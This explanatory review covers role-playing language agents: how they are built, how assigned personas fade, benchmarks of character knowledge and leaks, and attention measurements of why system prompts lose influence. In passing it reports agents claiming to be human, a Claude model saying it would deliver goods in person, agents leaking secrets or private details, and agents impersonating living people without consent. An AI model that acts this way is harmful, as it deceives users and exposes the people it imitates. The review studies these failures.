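# Risks and limits of role-playing language agents: persona fidelity, deception and the impersonation of real people

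## What role-playing language agents are and how they are built

A role-playing language agent is a system built on a large language model that speaks and acts as an assigned persona. The persona may be a fictional character, a historical figure, a member of a profession or a living individual, and has its own knowledge, style, traits and history. People use these agents for companionship, games and tutoring on services such as Character.AI, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for human subjects. According to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), early systems used rule-based templates, later ones imitated a character's way of speaking, and current ones are also designed to model personality and memory.

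Role-playing differs from personalization, though many products do both. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whose persona is involved, the user's in personalization and the agent's own in role-playing. A cooking assistant is personalized if it takes account of its user's vegetarian diet, and it is a role-playing agent if it answers as a bad-tempered French chef.

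### Models, prompts and context windows

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

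*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains two further steps that turn this predictor into something that converses. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and the developer places text before the whole exchange, hidden from the user, that describes who is speaking. In current products, this text goes in the system prompt. The prompt can be as short as "Always reply in French", an example from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), or it can run to pages of biography.

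The system prompt, any documents the operator adds and the conversation must all fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. The reply depends only on this text and the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers can change the parameters by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

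Commercial chat models have already gone through post-training, in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage harmful ones (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). This produces the default assistant, the helpful AI character that answers when nobody has assigned another. A role-playing agent built on such a model therefore has two characters, one from the developer's training and one from the operator's prompt. Much of what later goes wrong comes from how the two interact.

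### Three kinds of persona

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts personas into three types. A demographic persona represents a group. The prompt "You are a mathematician" is enough to create one, because the model supplies the rest from statistical stereotypes in its training text. A character persona represents an established figure, and developers build it from biographies, novels or films. An individualized persona is based on data about one person, such as a profile, conversations and past behavior, and the system keeps updating it.

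One agent can combine all three types of persona. Chen and colleagues give the example of Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor. This agent has a demographic persona (a Greek philosopher of antiquity) and a character persona (Socrates himself), and it acquires an individualized persona as it gets to know its student.

The type of persona determines what the agent can be checked against. A demographic persona can be right only on average. An agent playing Socrates can be checked against Plato's dialogues, and a copy of a living person can be compared with that person. But the scheme sorts personas by the source of their data, regardless of consent, so living celebrities are classed as character personas along with fictional characters such as Hermione Granger.

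### Building a Socrates tutor

If a small company wants to sell a Socrates chatbot that tutors teenagers in philosophy, the cheapest way to build it is to describe his background and manner in the system prompt, perhaps with a few example exchanges. Tseng and colleagues call prompting the predominant method. Because it needs no training, the company can replace Socrates with Hypatia in an afternoon.

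A prompt gives only weak control over the persona, however, because it is one piece of text among many in the context window. It also does not let the operator adjust how far the model moves from the default assistant. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) proposes a method that does. It runs the same model under two system prompts, the persona's and the default one, and amplifies the difference between the two sets of token scores by an adjustable strength. This makes words typical of the persona more likely and words typical of the generic assistant less likely.

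Next the company might add retrieval. It stores Plato's dialogues in a database, and a search step copies the relevant passages into the context window each time the student asks something. This helps the tutor get the *Meno* right, but it does not remove the model's other knowledge, which causes the first failure. When a student pastes in some broken Python code, the tutor debugs it in character as Socrates. Researchers call a reply that does not fit the role a character hallucination, and benchmark designers have built tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that an external knowledge base, the usual remedy for false statements, is wrong for this problem. The tutor already has too much knowledge, and should show ignorance or decline to answer.

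Fine-tuning can directly target character hallucination, in which an agent shows knowledge its character would not have. Chen and colleagues credit *Character-LLM* (2023), an early trainable role-playing agent, with introducing the term and with training agents to say that they lack such knowledge. Its dataset contained 14,300 dialogues for nine characters. This approach requires a new dataset and a new training run for every persona, which *Steer Model beyond Assistant* considers impractical for products that must switch personas, such as educational tutors.

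Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three small open models. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing its character. A stronger model answered prompts while playing that character, and they trained the smaller model to favor those answers over its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself, and they trained it on those too. The resulting personas held up better under prompts designed to break them than personas created with system prompts or by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Scores on common capability benchmarks did not fall.

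That is good evidence that training can give a model a stable temperament. But all 11 personas were temperaments, and the training changed the manner of replies more than their content. It would probably give the company a tutor who stays ironic and inquisitive under pressure, but the results don't show whether it would give one who cannot read Python.

The last method is stored memory. The system stores the character's history and its past conversations with the student, and retrieves what is relevant at the moment. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) divide this task into four abilities. The model has to base its behavior on the stored persona rather than on a famous name (anchoring), find the memories relevant to the conversation (selecting), keep to what the character could know at that time (bounding), and write a natural reply from the result (enacting).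 They tested 12 models on characters from 16 novels. A language model judged the results on a ten-point scale, with its scores calibrated to human ratings. A prompt that organized the persona around these four abilities raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 7.95 to 8.12, level with the much larger GLM-4.7 on an ordinary prompt.

The gain is real but small, and it is weakest on the Python problem, where an agent must handle questions beyond its character's knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on such questions rose from 6.63 to 6.92 in English but fell from 7.36 to 7.07 in Chinese. Memory can help an agent remember a student's name and last week's argument, but it does much less to stop the agent from using knowledge its character shouldn't have.

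### Two meanings of persona drift

The Socrates tutor's second failure takes longer to appear. For half an hour it answers every question with a question. Then the student mentions an essay due tomorrow, and the tutor produces a five-point outline with a suggested thesis. The company was selling a tutor that teaches by asking questions, so the product has stopped working, although the student may be happy with the outline.

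In the first sense of persona drift, an assigned character fades into the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and the replies came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. The longest conversations came to 110,000 tokens or fewer and all fit inside their model's context window, so the persona prompt was never cut off. Li and colleagues, who had earlier found prompted instructions fading within eight rounds, suspected that the model gives the opening prompt less weight as the conversation grows.

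In the second sense of the term, the default assistant slides into another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models no persona and let them talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models' internal activity moved away from the assistant character in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but stayed close to it when they helped with coding and writing. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model to its assistant character only loosely.

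The two findings point in opposite directions but are fairly compatible. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models lost their assigned characters faster when users gave them tasks than when users asked the characters about themselves. Requests for practical help seem to move a model toward the assistant persona, whatever persona it starts from, while emotional disclosure and talk about the model's own nature seem to move it away. If so, a model playing Socrates would drift toward the assistant when a student asks for help with an essay, and might become neither Socrates nor the assistant when the student confides in it.

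Coding does not always preserve a model's outward manner as an assistant. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models unrelated questions both after a long, real coding session and after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after the filler. A model that would normally disclaim any preference among programming languages might, after the session, name Python as its favorite. The two teams measured different things over very different lengths, which may explain why their results disagree. In *ContextEcho*, the shift often appeared early instead of building up, and a single short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, although results from control reminders suggest that the interruption may matter more than its wording.

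### "I am human" as a line in a play

The student asks the tutor whether a real person is there, and the tutor, in character as Socrates, replies that he is a man like any other. Is that reply a lie?

Shanahan and colleagues treat a model's claim to be human as a line spoken in a role. The model continues the text in the way that best fits the character so far, and human characters call themselves human. In their view, the model has no authentic voice underneath that could be lying, and "it is role-play all the way down". They compare the model to an improvising actor, who develops a part without a script as the scene goes on, and to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object. If a user asks such a system to reveal its object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well.

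Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent can say something false, and suggest how to tell them apart. If the agent is making things up, its answer varies when someone regenerates the reply. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answer stays the same. If it is playing a deceiver, it tells different stories to listeners who know different things, so one person can expose it by posing as two customers. An agent playing Socrates would probably pass these tests as honest when it claims to be a man, because the claim is true of Socrates and the agent would repeat it to everyone.

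Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models before fine-tuning and said it was unclear how fine-tuning affected their metaphor. Marks and colleagues have since extended the account to the default assistant, which they treat as one more character that post-training selects and refines. This would explain why assistants sometimes talk as if they were human when nobody has asked them to. In one of their examples, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, including whether a model might have goals of its own outside any character.

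Neither version settles much for the student who believes the line. This is the third failure, and the student need not think that Socrates is alive, only that a human tutor is typing under a stage name. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is in a theater. The role-play account explains where the agent's sentence came from but assumes nothing about what its audience knows. Shanahan and colleagues write that a vulnerable user who believes the agent has feelings is open to manipulation, and that someone who has sent real money to a fraudulent agent will find little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part. They offer no recommendations, so it remains open who owes the student the truth: the operator who wrote the prompt, the developer who trained the model, or the character itself when the student sincerely asks.

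### The same method applied to a living teacher

The company could replace Plato's dialogues with two years of recorded lessons and emails from a philosophy teacher at the student's school. The engineering would stay the same, including the prompt template, the search step and the memory. The agent would then be a digital twin, meant to answer as one real person would. Presenting it as the teacher without her permission would be impersonation, as would presenting any agent as the holder of a real teaching license.

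The earlier failures do more harm when the agent imitates a real teacher. If it makes something up, the student attributes the claim to her. If it starts writing essays for students, she appears to be helping them cheat. Socrates could not consent to being imitated either, but a living teacher could lose her job over what the agent does. A student who mistakes the agent for her may also tell it things meant only for her. Chen and colleagues add that agents modeled on specific people can reveal private details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

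Researchers study these failures with benchmarks that score replies against a character's source material, measurements of activity inside the models, and conversations of a hundred rounds. Some studies compare simulated individuals with the real people. Audits and surveys provide evidence on whether users know what they are talking to. Evidence of harm to users, and to people imitated without consent, comes largely from documented cases. Legal texts and platform rules set out operators' obligations to both groups.

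## Benchmark tests of how faithfully models play a character

A benchmark gives every model the same questions or tasks and scores the results by fixed rules. Designers of benchmarks for role-playing agents divide persona fidelity into parts, mainly the character's knowledge, speech, personality and decisions. An agent can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, the Socrates tutor may imitate Socrates' ironic questioning well but also debug the student's Python, which Socrates could not have known.

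Each part needs its own scoring method. Knowledge is the simplest to score, because the source material usually settles whether a character could know a fact. Style is harder. Early researchers measured how much wording an agent's reply shared with a reference reply, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PersonaEval* that a character can answer the same question well in many ways. Researchers have increasingly turned to LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' replies. To test personality, researchers interview the agent and compare the result with what is known of the character. To test decisions, they compare the agent's choice with the one the character makes in the source, or with the choice that a stated trait requires.

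*Character-R1* (2026) describes CharacterBench, which divides fidelity into 11 dimensions and contains 22,859 human-annotated samples covering 3,956 characters. The benchmark separates qualities that should show in every reply, such as believability, from those that show only when something calls for them, such as memory, and it includes questions written to draw out the second kind. Without such questions, a long conversation could fail to test whether an agent reveals something its character shouldn't know.

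### Early designs, 2023 to 2025

*Character-LLM* tested its agents by interview, with 1,307 questions across nine characters. GPT-3.5 graded the answers on a seven-point scale for memory, values, personality, hallucination and stability. The trained agents, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, beat two prompted models of the same size and came close to ChatGPT at the time. They struggled only on values, where *Character-LLM* suggests that their shorter answers may have lowered their scores. Those scores may therefore reflect the grader as much as the agents.

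RoleLLM, also from 2023, came with a larger data set, RoleBench, which has 100 character profiles and 168,000 dialogues, according to *PersonaArena* (2026). RoleBench scores a reply with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that the reply and a reference answer share in the same order. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this an implicit test of hallucination, because it never checks directly whether the character could know what it has said. A reply that matches most of the reference but adds one impossible fact could still score well.

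InCharacter (2024) tested personality rather than wording. It interviewed agents as a psychologist might, and found that an agent could imitate a character's language without matching the character psychologically. CoSER (2025) gathered material on about 18,000 literary characters and used it to train two models that outperformed earlier ones. Because the dialogues come from published novels and can include a character's unspoken thoughts, researchers can compare an agent's responses with what the novelist wrote.

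The scores from these projects are for models that are now outdated. The test designs are less dated, and character hallucination is still a problem.

### A young Harry Potter and the flying car

Socrates lived more than two thousand years before the programming language Python existed, so it is easy to see that a model playing him should not know about it. Ahn and colleagues set a harder test by placing characters at a specific point in their own stories. They wrote 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Some questions concern events still to come. Others concern past events that the character either witnessed or missed, such as the Christmas when Harry received his Invisibility Cloak and Hermione was not there.

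In one item, the model plays Harry in his first year at Hogwarts and is instructed to mention nothing that happens after the chosen moment. An interviewer asks how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, which happens at the start of his second year. In the reference answer, Harry is puzzled and says that he and Ron haven't done that. A model that fails might describe the thrill of the flight.

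The model makes this mistake because it was trained on the rest of the series. The car, the barrier and Harry's feelings occur together in that text, so a question that mentions the car makes a description of the flight a likely continuation. To answer as a first-year Harry, who has no flight to remember, the model has to recognize the event, work out when it happens, and then write as if it knew nothing about it. Knowing the books better helps with the first two steps but makes the last one harder.

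In 2024, GPT-4o answered 46% of the questions about the future acceptably, against 90% of those about events the character had witnessed. Ahn and colleagues then had the same model identify the book and chapter of the event before replying as Harry. If the event lay in the future, the role-player's prompt included a hint not to answer. The score on future questions rose to 94.5%. GPT-4o could evidently date the flight of the car all along, but it did not use that information while speaking as Harry.

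Later models have the same weakness. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked whether the character would know a modern concept or a person from another world. In a separate run, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and an option to decline. GPT-5.5 recognized that the character wouldn't know 86.9% of the time, but declined only 45.2% of the factual questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with 94.0% and 64.4%.

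Han and colleagues also checked whether the models were guessing. When a model had denied that its character knew a person but then picked the correct fact about that person, they asked it another question about the same person, this time while it played that person. GPT-5.5 was right in 510 of 519 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388. This is good evidence that the models had the knowledge and failed to hold it back. The multiple-choice format probably makes this failure more likely, because it lists the right answer and leaves no room for a vague or evasive reply in character.

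### When the secret is in the prompt

A character can also reveal information from the model's context window that the character should not know. In many games, the software gives the model a full description of the scene, including things the character cannot see or hear. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gives the example of two mechanics who talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then wants to know what the mechanics were discussing, and the character reveals both the object and its hiding place.

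Zhang wrote 480 scenes of this kind, each with a twin that differs only in the secret. The score is the percentage of replies that contain the scene's own secret minus the percentage that contain the twin's. Lucky guesses cancel out, so a model that only guesses scores zero, and one that always leaks scores 100. Across 11 models with publicly downloadable weights, the average score was 67 for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech out of earshot. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them directly what the character could perceive.

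Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 or less in all main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored no more than 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, but fell to 3 when it reasoned longer before replying. These models still passed on what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of control scenes, so they were not simply withholding information.

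This looks better than the results for GPT-5.5 in *CHARM*, but the models differ in age and the tests give them different information. Zhang's scenes state what the character can perceive, whereas nothing tells a model playing young Harry which events come from later books. Even the good results depend partly on layout. When Zhang rearranged the scene description and reworded the character sheet and the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 for unheard speech. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, went from 0 to 62 when only the layout of the scene changed. A game studio that tests its characters with one prompt template can't assume that the result will hold for another.

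### The price of teaching a character ignorance

*Character-LLM* trained its agents to express ignorance of things outside their characters' worlds. It used fewer than 100 "protective scenes" for each character, in which someone repeatedly asks about such things and the character responds with confusion. When asked for a sorting program in Python, an agent playing Beethoven with this training asked what the question meant, while one without it answered the question. *Character-LLM* reports no harm to the agents' other abilities.

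Young Harry is a riskier case. Fine-tuning rewards any pattern that separates the questions a model should refuse from the ones it should answer. With Beethoven, the topic is enough, since he can be baffled by anything to do with software. Young Harry should know about the troll he fights in his first year but not about the flying car, and the two events differ only in date. They involve the same people, the same school and the same sort of adventure. A model that does not learn the dates can still fit the training examples that teach it what Harry doesn't know by refusing all questions about Hogwarts adventures, including those about the troll.

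That argument is based on how training works, and the interviews in *Character-LLM* were a poor test of it. Ahn and colleagues reviewed the interview questions and found that only 57 were about the future, all drawn from another era or another story. Other ways of limiting what a character knows do show the trade-off. For *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels, 2,442 about facts the character could know at that point in the story and 1,944 about facts it could not. They tested a memory system that stores scenes and facts separately for each character. When they removed the store of facts, the agent correctly refused 93.1% of the questions about facts the character could not know, but it answered only 10.8% of those about facts it could.

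An ordinary average over all the questions would give that agent 47%, a respectable score for a character who remembers almost nothing. Tang and colleagues use a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either half is low:

F = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/R + n₂/S)

Here R is the accuracy on the n₁ permitted questions and S is the accuracy on the n₂ forbidden ones. The forgetful agent scores 17.8%. The complete system answered 68.1% of the permitted questions and refused 81.2% of the forbidden ones, for a score of 73.3%.

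Zhang found a similar drawback when models had to filter the scene themselves. Across six models, the use of permitted content fell by 41 points for private messages and 29 points for speech. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, started reporting only that somebody had said something in Japanese, even when its character understood Japanese. The hints that Ahn and colleagues gave their models also lowered recall of witnessed events by 5 to 7 points in three of four models, but each drop could be due to chance because there were only 100 such questions.

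The most effective method in Zhang's experiments was to have software edit the scene before the model saw it, removing whatever the character could not perceive. This stopped the leaks without affecting permitted content. A game studio can filter a private message this way, but not a novel that the model learned in training.

### Stated traits and actual choices

Most of these tests score what a character says, but *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what it does. Each of its 2,460 tasks gives a model the profile of an invented person, with hundreds of attributes, and an errand whose outcome should depend on one or more of them. In one example, the profile includes a vegan diet and the errand is to order dinner, but the instructions never mention veganism. The errand comes in four forms: a questionnaire, a chat in which the other party keeps suggesting meat or fish,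 a restaurant website, and a desktop application. On the website, a program checks every dish in the submitted order.

Code of this kind makes about four-fifths of the checks, and an LLM judge handles the rest, mainly in the chats. Here is how some of the 20 models did, in percentages of tasks passed:

| Model | One trait tested | Several traits tested | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
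| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 69.6 | 76.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 79.1 | 58.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | 59.8 |

The best models act according to the persona in their prompt most of the time. Weaker models fall behind mainly when a task tests several traits. Three checks are harder to pass than one even if the traits do not interfere with each other, so the drop in their performance does not prove that a longer list of traits overloads them.

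Models still sometimes answer questions in character but act out of character. On the 140 errands that existed in all four forms, GPT-6 Sol's pass rate was 18.6 percentage points higher on questionnaires than on desktop tasks. Some of that gap may come from clicking errors, but models also acted out of character when they had no trouble operating the device. In another task, a model with the profile of someone wary of social media had to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated it without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps, while GPT-6 Sol chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app.

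GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of the 140 errands in each of the four forms, but only 64% of them in all four. Chance explains part of this gap. When Huang and colleagues ran two other models three times on the same tasks, the runs agreed on the verdict for a task in 74% to 92% of cases. A company can rely on the overall ranking to within a few points, but one successful dinner order is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

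Acting in character is also different from doing a job well. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) gives models professional and social roles, scores role-play and task performance separately, and treats invented real-world details as a drawback. For example, an agent playing a doctor could sound and make decisions like one but still invent a clinic.

### Questions that the persona does not settle

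Huang and colleagues always put the deciding trait into the profile, but real profiles often lack it. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "Would you marry me?", where the answer depends on things that a short description leaves out. They took 300 such questions and the characters' answers from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*. They hid the names and kept only the answerer's age, gender and relationship to the person asking. Three annotators then listed the missing traits most likely to affect the answer, such as whether the person is shy.

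The model must produce that list. Su and colleagues conclude that leading models can do this, though they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The disagreement among human annotators may be more telling. On average, only 59% of the traits that one annotator listed matched those of the others. For example, annotators from different economic backgrounds might disagree about whether a person's finances matter to a spending decision.

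In a sample of 400 lines ending in a question mark, about a quarter had answers that depended on the persona, and most of those asked for a choice. An agent that hasn't been given the relevant trait will usually choose anyway, and its choice may be plausible. A benchmark that marks the choice wrong because the sitcom character chose differently penalizes the agent for lacking information it was never given. A researcher who treats the choice as the view of the person being portrayed is also mistaken, because the agent had no information about that view.

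### Can a language model judge the acting?

Evaluations of style and personality still depend heavily on LLM judges. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such judges can tell who is speaking, a more basic task than grading a performance. They showed models two turns of dialogue from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video. The first speaker was named, and the model had to pick the second from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty students averaged 90.8%.

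In one example, Harry silently wonders why Ron doesn't understand, and someone tells him he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% probability that the speaker was Hermione and 10% that it was Ron. It relied on the reply's tone, which seemed too measured for Ron, and missed the clue in Harry's thought.

The two percentages come from different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer no more than 50% confidence, which cut more than 110,000 candidates to 28,565. Models would do better on an unfiltered set. The students answered questions that a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. Those questions may not be hard for people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the filtering is unlikely to explain all of it. Several models almost always ranked the right speaker among their top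 two choices. Models trained to reason at length did better than the rest.

The test differs from judging in that a judge normally knows which character it is grading. But a judge that cannot tell Ron's lines from Hermione's, even when given both profiles, is unlikely to notice when an agent playing Ron starts to sound like Hermione. Two versions of ByteDance's Doubao model that had been fine-tuned for role-play were worse at identifying speakers than the ordinary versions.

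Judges may also give higher scores to less faithful role-play. When the hints from Ahn and colleagues stopped GPT-4o from revealing the future, its personality score from a GPT-4 judge fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. Ahn and colleagues think the judge favored agents that freely disclosed information over those that said they did not know. Checking a reply against a written answer is far easier than deciding whether it sounds like the character, and the same judge was much more accurate on questions of knowledge once they told it what the character had and had not experienced at that point.

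Later benchmarks rely less on judges. Zhang's scoring program checks replies for particular objects and places, and it agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. Huang and colleagues inspect shopping carts and files, and Tang and colleagues match replies to multiple-choice answers. These methods help to test knowledge and decisions, but Tang and colleagues used an LLM judge again to test whether their agents also made better characters in a story.

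### Short exchanges, famous characters and open decisions

Most of these tests are brief. Ahn and colleagues ask one question at a time, Zhou and colleagues show two turns, and Zhang's longest test adds four neutral exchanges before the question. A role-playing tutor that passes them all could still lose its character after an hour, and detecting that would take a different kind of experiment.

The characters in these benchmarks are often famous, and Ahn and colleagues chose their novels partly because models already know them well. Familiar characters suit a test of whether a model can withhold knowledge, but they make other scores hard to interpret. A model that plays Hermione convincingly may be following the persona in its prompt or repeating what it absorbed from the books and their fans. The invented people in *AgentPersonaBench* and the invented characters in some of Zhang's scenes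 avoid this problem. A high score for Hermione is weak evidence of how well a model would play an unknown character, and weaker evidence of how well it would imitate a living teacher, which can be tested only by comparing the model with that teacher. Scores for villains are also hard to interpret, because a model may play them poorly as a result of its safety training rather than a failure to understand the part.

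Many decisions about how to play a character have no true answer, so benchmark designers must choose a rule before they can count errors. *Concept Incongruence* (2025), for example, asks models to play people who have died and questions them about events after their deaths. It assumes that the character should not know the answers, but it accepts that a character who answers everything would also be plausible.

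The company with the Socrates tutor has the same problem. It can test whether the tutor writes Python, and it can check the tutor's account of the *Meno* against Plato. But no dialogue shows Socrates with a student whose essay is due the next morning, so the company has to decide how much help its tutor should give and write its own test.

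## Theories and internal measurements of why a persona fades

When the Socrates tutor starts writing essay outlines, the description of Socrates is still at the top of the context window, and the model can draw on it for every token it produces. One explanation for the change is that the model gives the description less weight as the conversation grows. Another line of research examines what moves a model toward or away from the default assistant character. Researchers have tested both ideas by measuring activity inside models, mostly small or medium-sized ones whose parameters are public.

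### Two chatbots and a probe question

The attention explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who had two copies of one chat model talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test, each with its own system prompt. In one pairing, the user's prompt required joyful replies and the agent's required French.

To test the agent at a given round, Li and colleagues took the conversation up to that point, replaced the user's latest message with a fixed probe question, and had the agent answer again. The French-speaking agent, for example, might have to say what it does in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case using a language detector's confidence score for French. This avoided the LLM judges that many persona benchmarks depend on. They wrote 100 system prompts with matching probes and programs, and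 averaged the scores over 200 conversations, each using a random pair of the prompts.

Over the eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. In the pairing above, the agent would speak less French and become more joyful. Li and colleagues ruled out the partner's instruction as the cause of the loss after another run in which the partner had no system prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

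Most of the prompts were simple rules about language or answer format, because a program had to check the answers. Only one of the five categories concerned the agent's character. Results for rules such as "Always reply in French" may not carry over to traits such as a style of teaching.

### The system prompt's share of attention

A model of this kind consists of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. Before the model produces a token, each head compares the current position with every token in the context and gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

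αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and αᵢ is its weight. The head adds up information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. Li and colleagues tracked the share that falls on the system prompt at step t, which is the sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens:

π(t) = Σ αᵢ, for all tokens i in the system prompt

If an attention head weighted every token equally, π(t) would be the prompt's share of the text. A 200-token prompt would get 50% of the attention in a 400-token context and 5% in a 4,000-token context. The share would fall smoothly with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it. During a 400-token reply that began at token 400, it would drop from 50% to 25%.

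Li and colleagues' measurements in the smaller LLaMA2-7B looked different. π(t) stayed almost level within each of the agent's replies but fell sharply from one reply to the next. They illustrate this with one attention head over 12 conversations, so other heads may behave differently. Training on human feedback raised the prompt's share of attention in this model but did not stop the decline.

### Why the share might fall in steps

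Li and colleagues explain the steps with a geometric argument about a simplified model. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions (8,192 in LLaMA2-chat-70B). The arrows for the system prompt point in broadly similar directions, so they fit inside a narrow cone. The cone is convex, which means that stretching an arrow inside it or adding two such arrows always gives another arrow inside it.

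When the simplified model writes, attention makes each new arrow by adding up earlier ones with positive weights. If the model's other operations also keep arrows inside the cone, as Li and colleagues assume, the new arrows can leave it only slightly. The agent's own reply therefore stays close to the prompt, which fits the level stretches. The model doesn't generate the user's words, so their arrows can point anywhere. Each user turn widens the cone needed to hold the whole conversation, and the prompt's original cone makes up a smaller part of it, which fits the drops.

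This argument makes the pattern plausible but proves little about real models. The simplified model lacks the layers that process each token separately. Li and colleagues also treat the volume of a cone as similar to the share of attention, without deriving one from the other. They prove that randomly chosen user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the entire space, but the proof requires more than 32,768 such tokens (4 × 8,192), and LLaMA 2's context window holds 4,096.

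### Split-softmax

If the prompt gets too little attention, an obvious remedy is to give it more. Li and colleagues propose a method called split-softmax, which changes the weights in every attention head after the model has calculated them. It raises the prompt's share from π(t) to π(t)ᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1:

For a token in the system prompt: αᵢ′ = αᵢ × π(t)ᵏ / π(t)

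For any other token: αᵢ′ = αᵢ × (1 − π(t)ᵏ) / (1 − π(t))

At k = 1, nothing changes. At k = 0.5, a share of 50% rises to 71% and a share of 5% rises to 22%, so the correction is proportionally larger when the prompt has faded more.

The model also uses the rest of the conversation to answer well, so taking attention away from it can make answers worse. Li and colleagues measured this effect as a drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and compared three methods at equal drops. Split-softmax generally kept the agent to its instruction at least as well as repeating the system prompt or using classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. But when the drop in accuracy was small, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repetition did better later. The comparison used only five of the 100 system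 prompts.

### Does fading attention cause the drift?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only "the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". Both increase as a conversation gets longer, but so do the amount of text in the partner's style and the number of replies in which the agent has already slipped. Either of these could cause the drift instead. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that attention decay is the cause, because extra attention to a prompt could strengthen a persona whatever had weakened it.

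Attention weights are also a poor guide to what influences a model's behavior. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of five messages inserted into a model's context. The message with scrambled words received the most attention but had no effect on behavior. The only message that changed behavior received a moderate amount.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the prompt's influence more directly. Xiang gave a model two prompts that differed by as little as one word, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal states along the passage, where any difference had to come from the prompt. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55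 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size when t increases tenfold.

Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew as the text got longer, enough to cancel the dilution that would occur if a head weighted all tokens equally. In a deep layer of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, this cut α from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang boosted the start of the passage equally strongly instead of the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53. A boost tuned separately for each head stopped or reversed the fading, but made the model much worse at predicting text.

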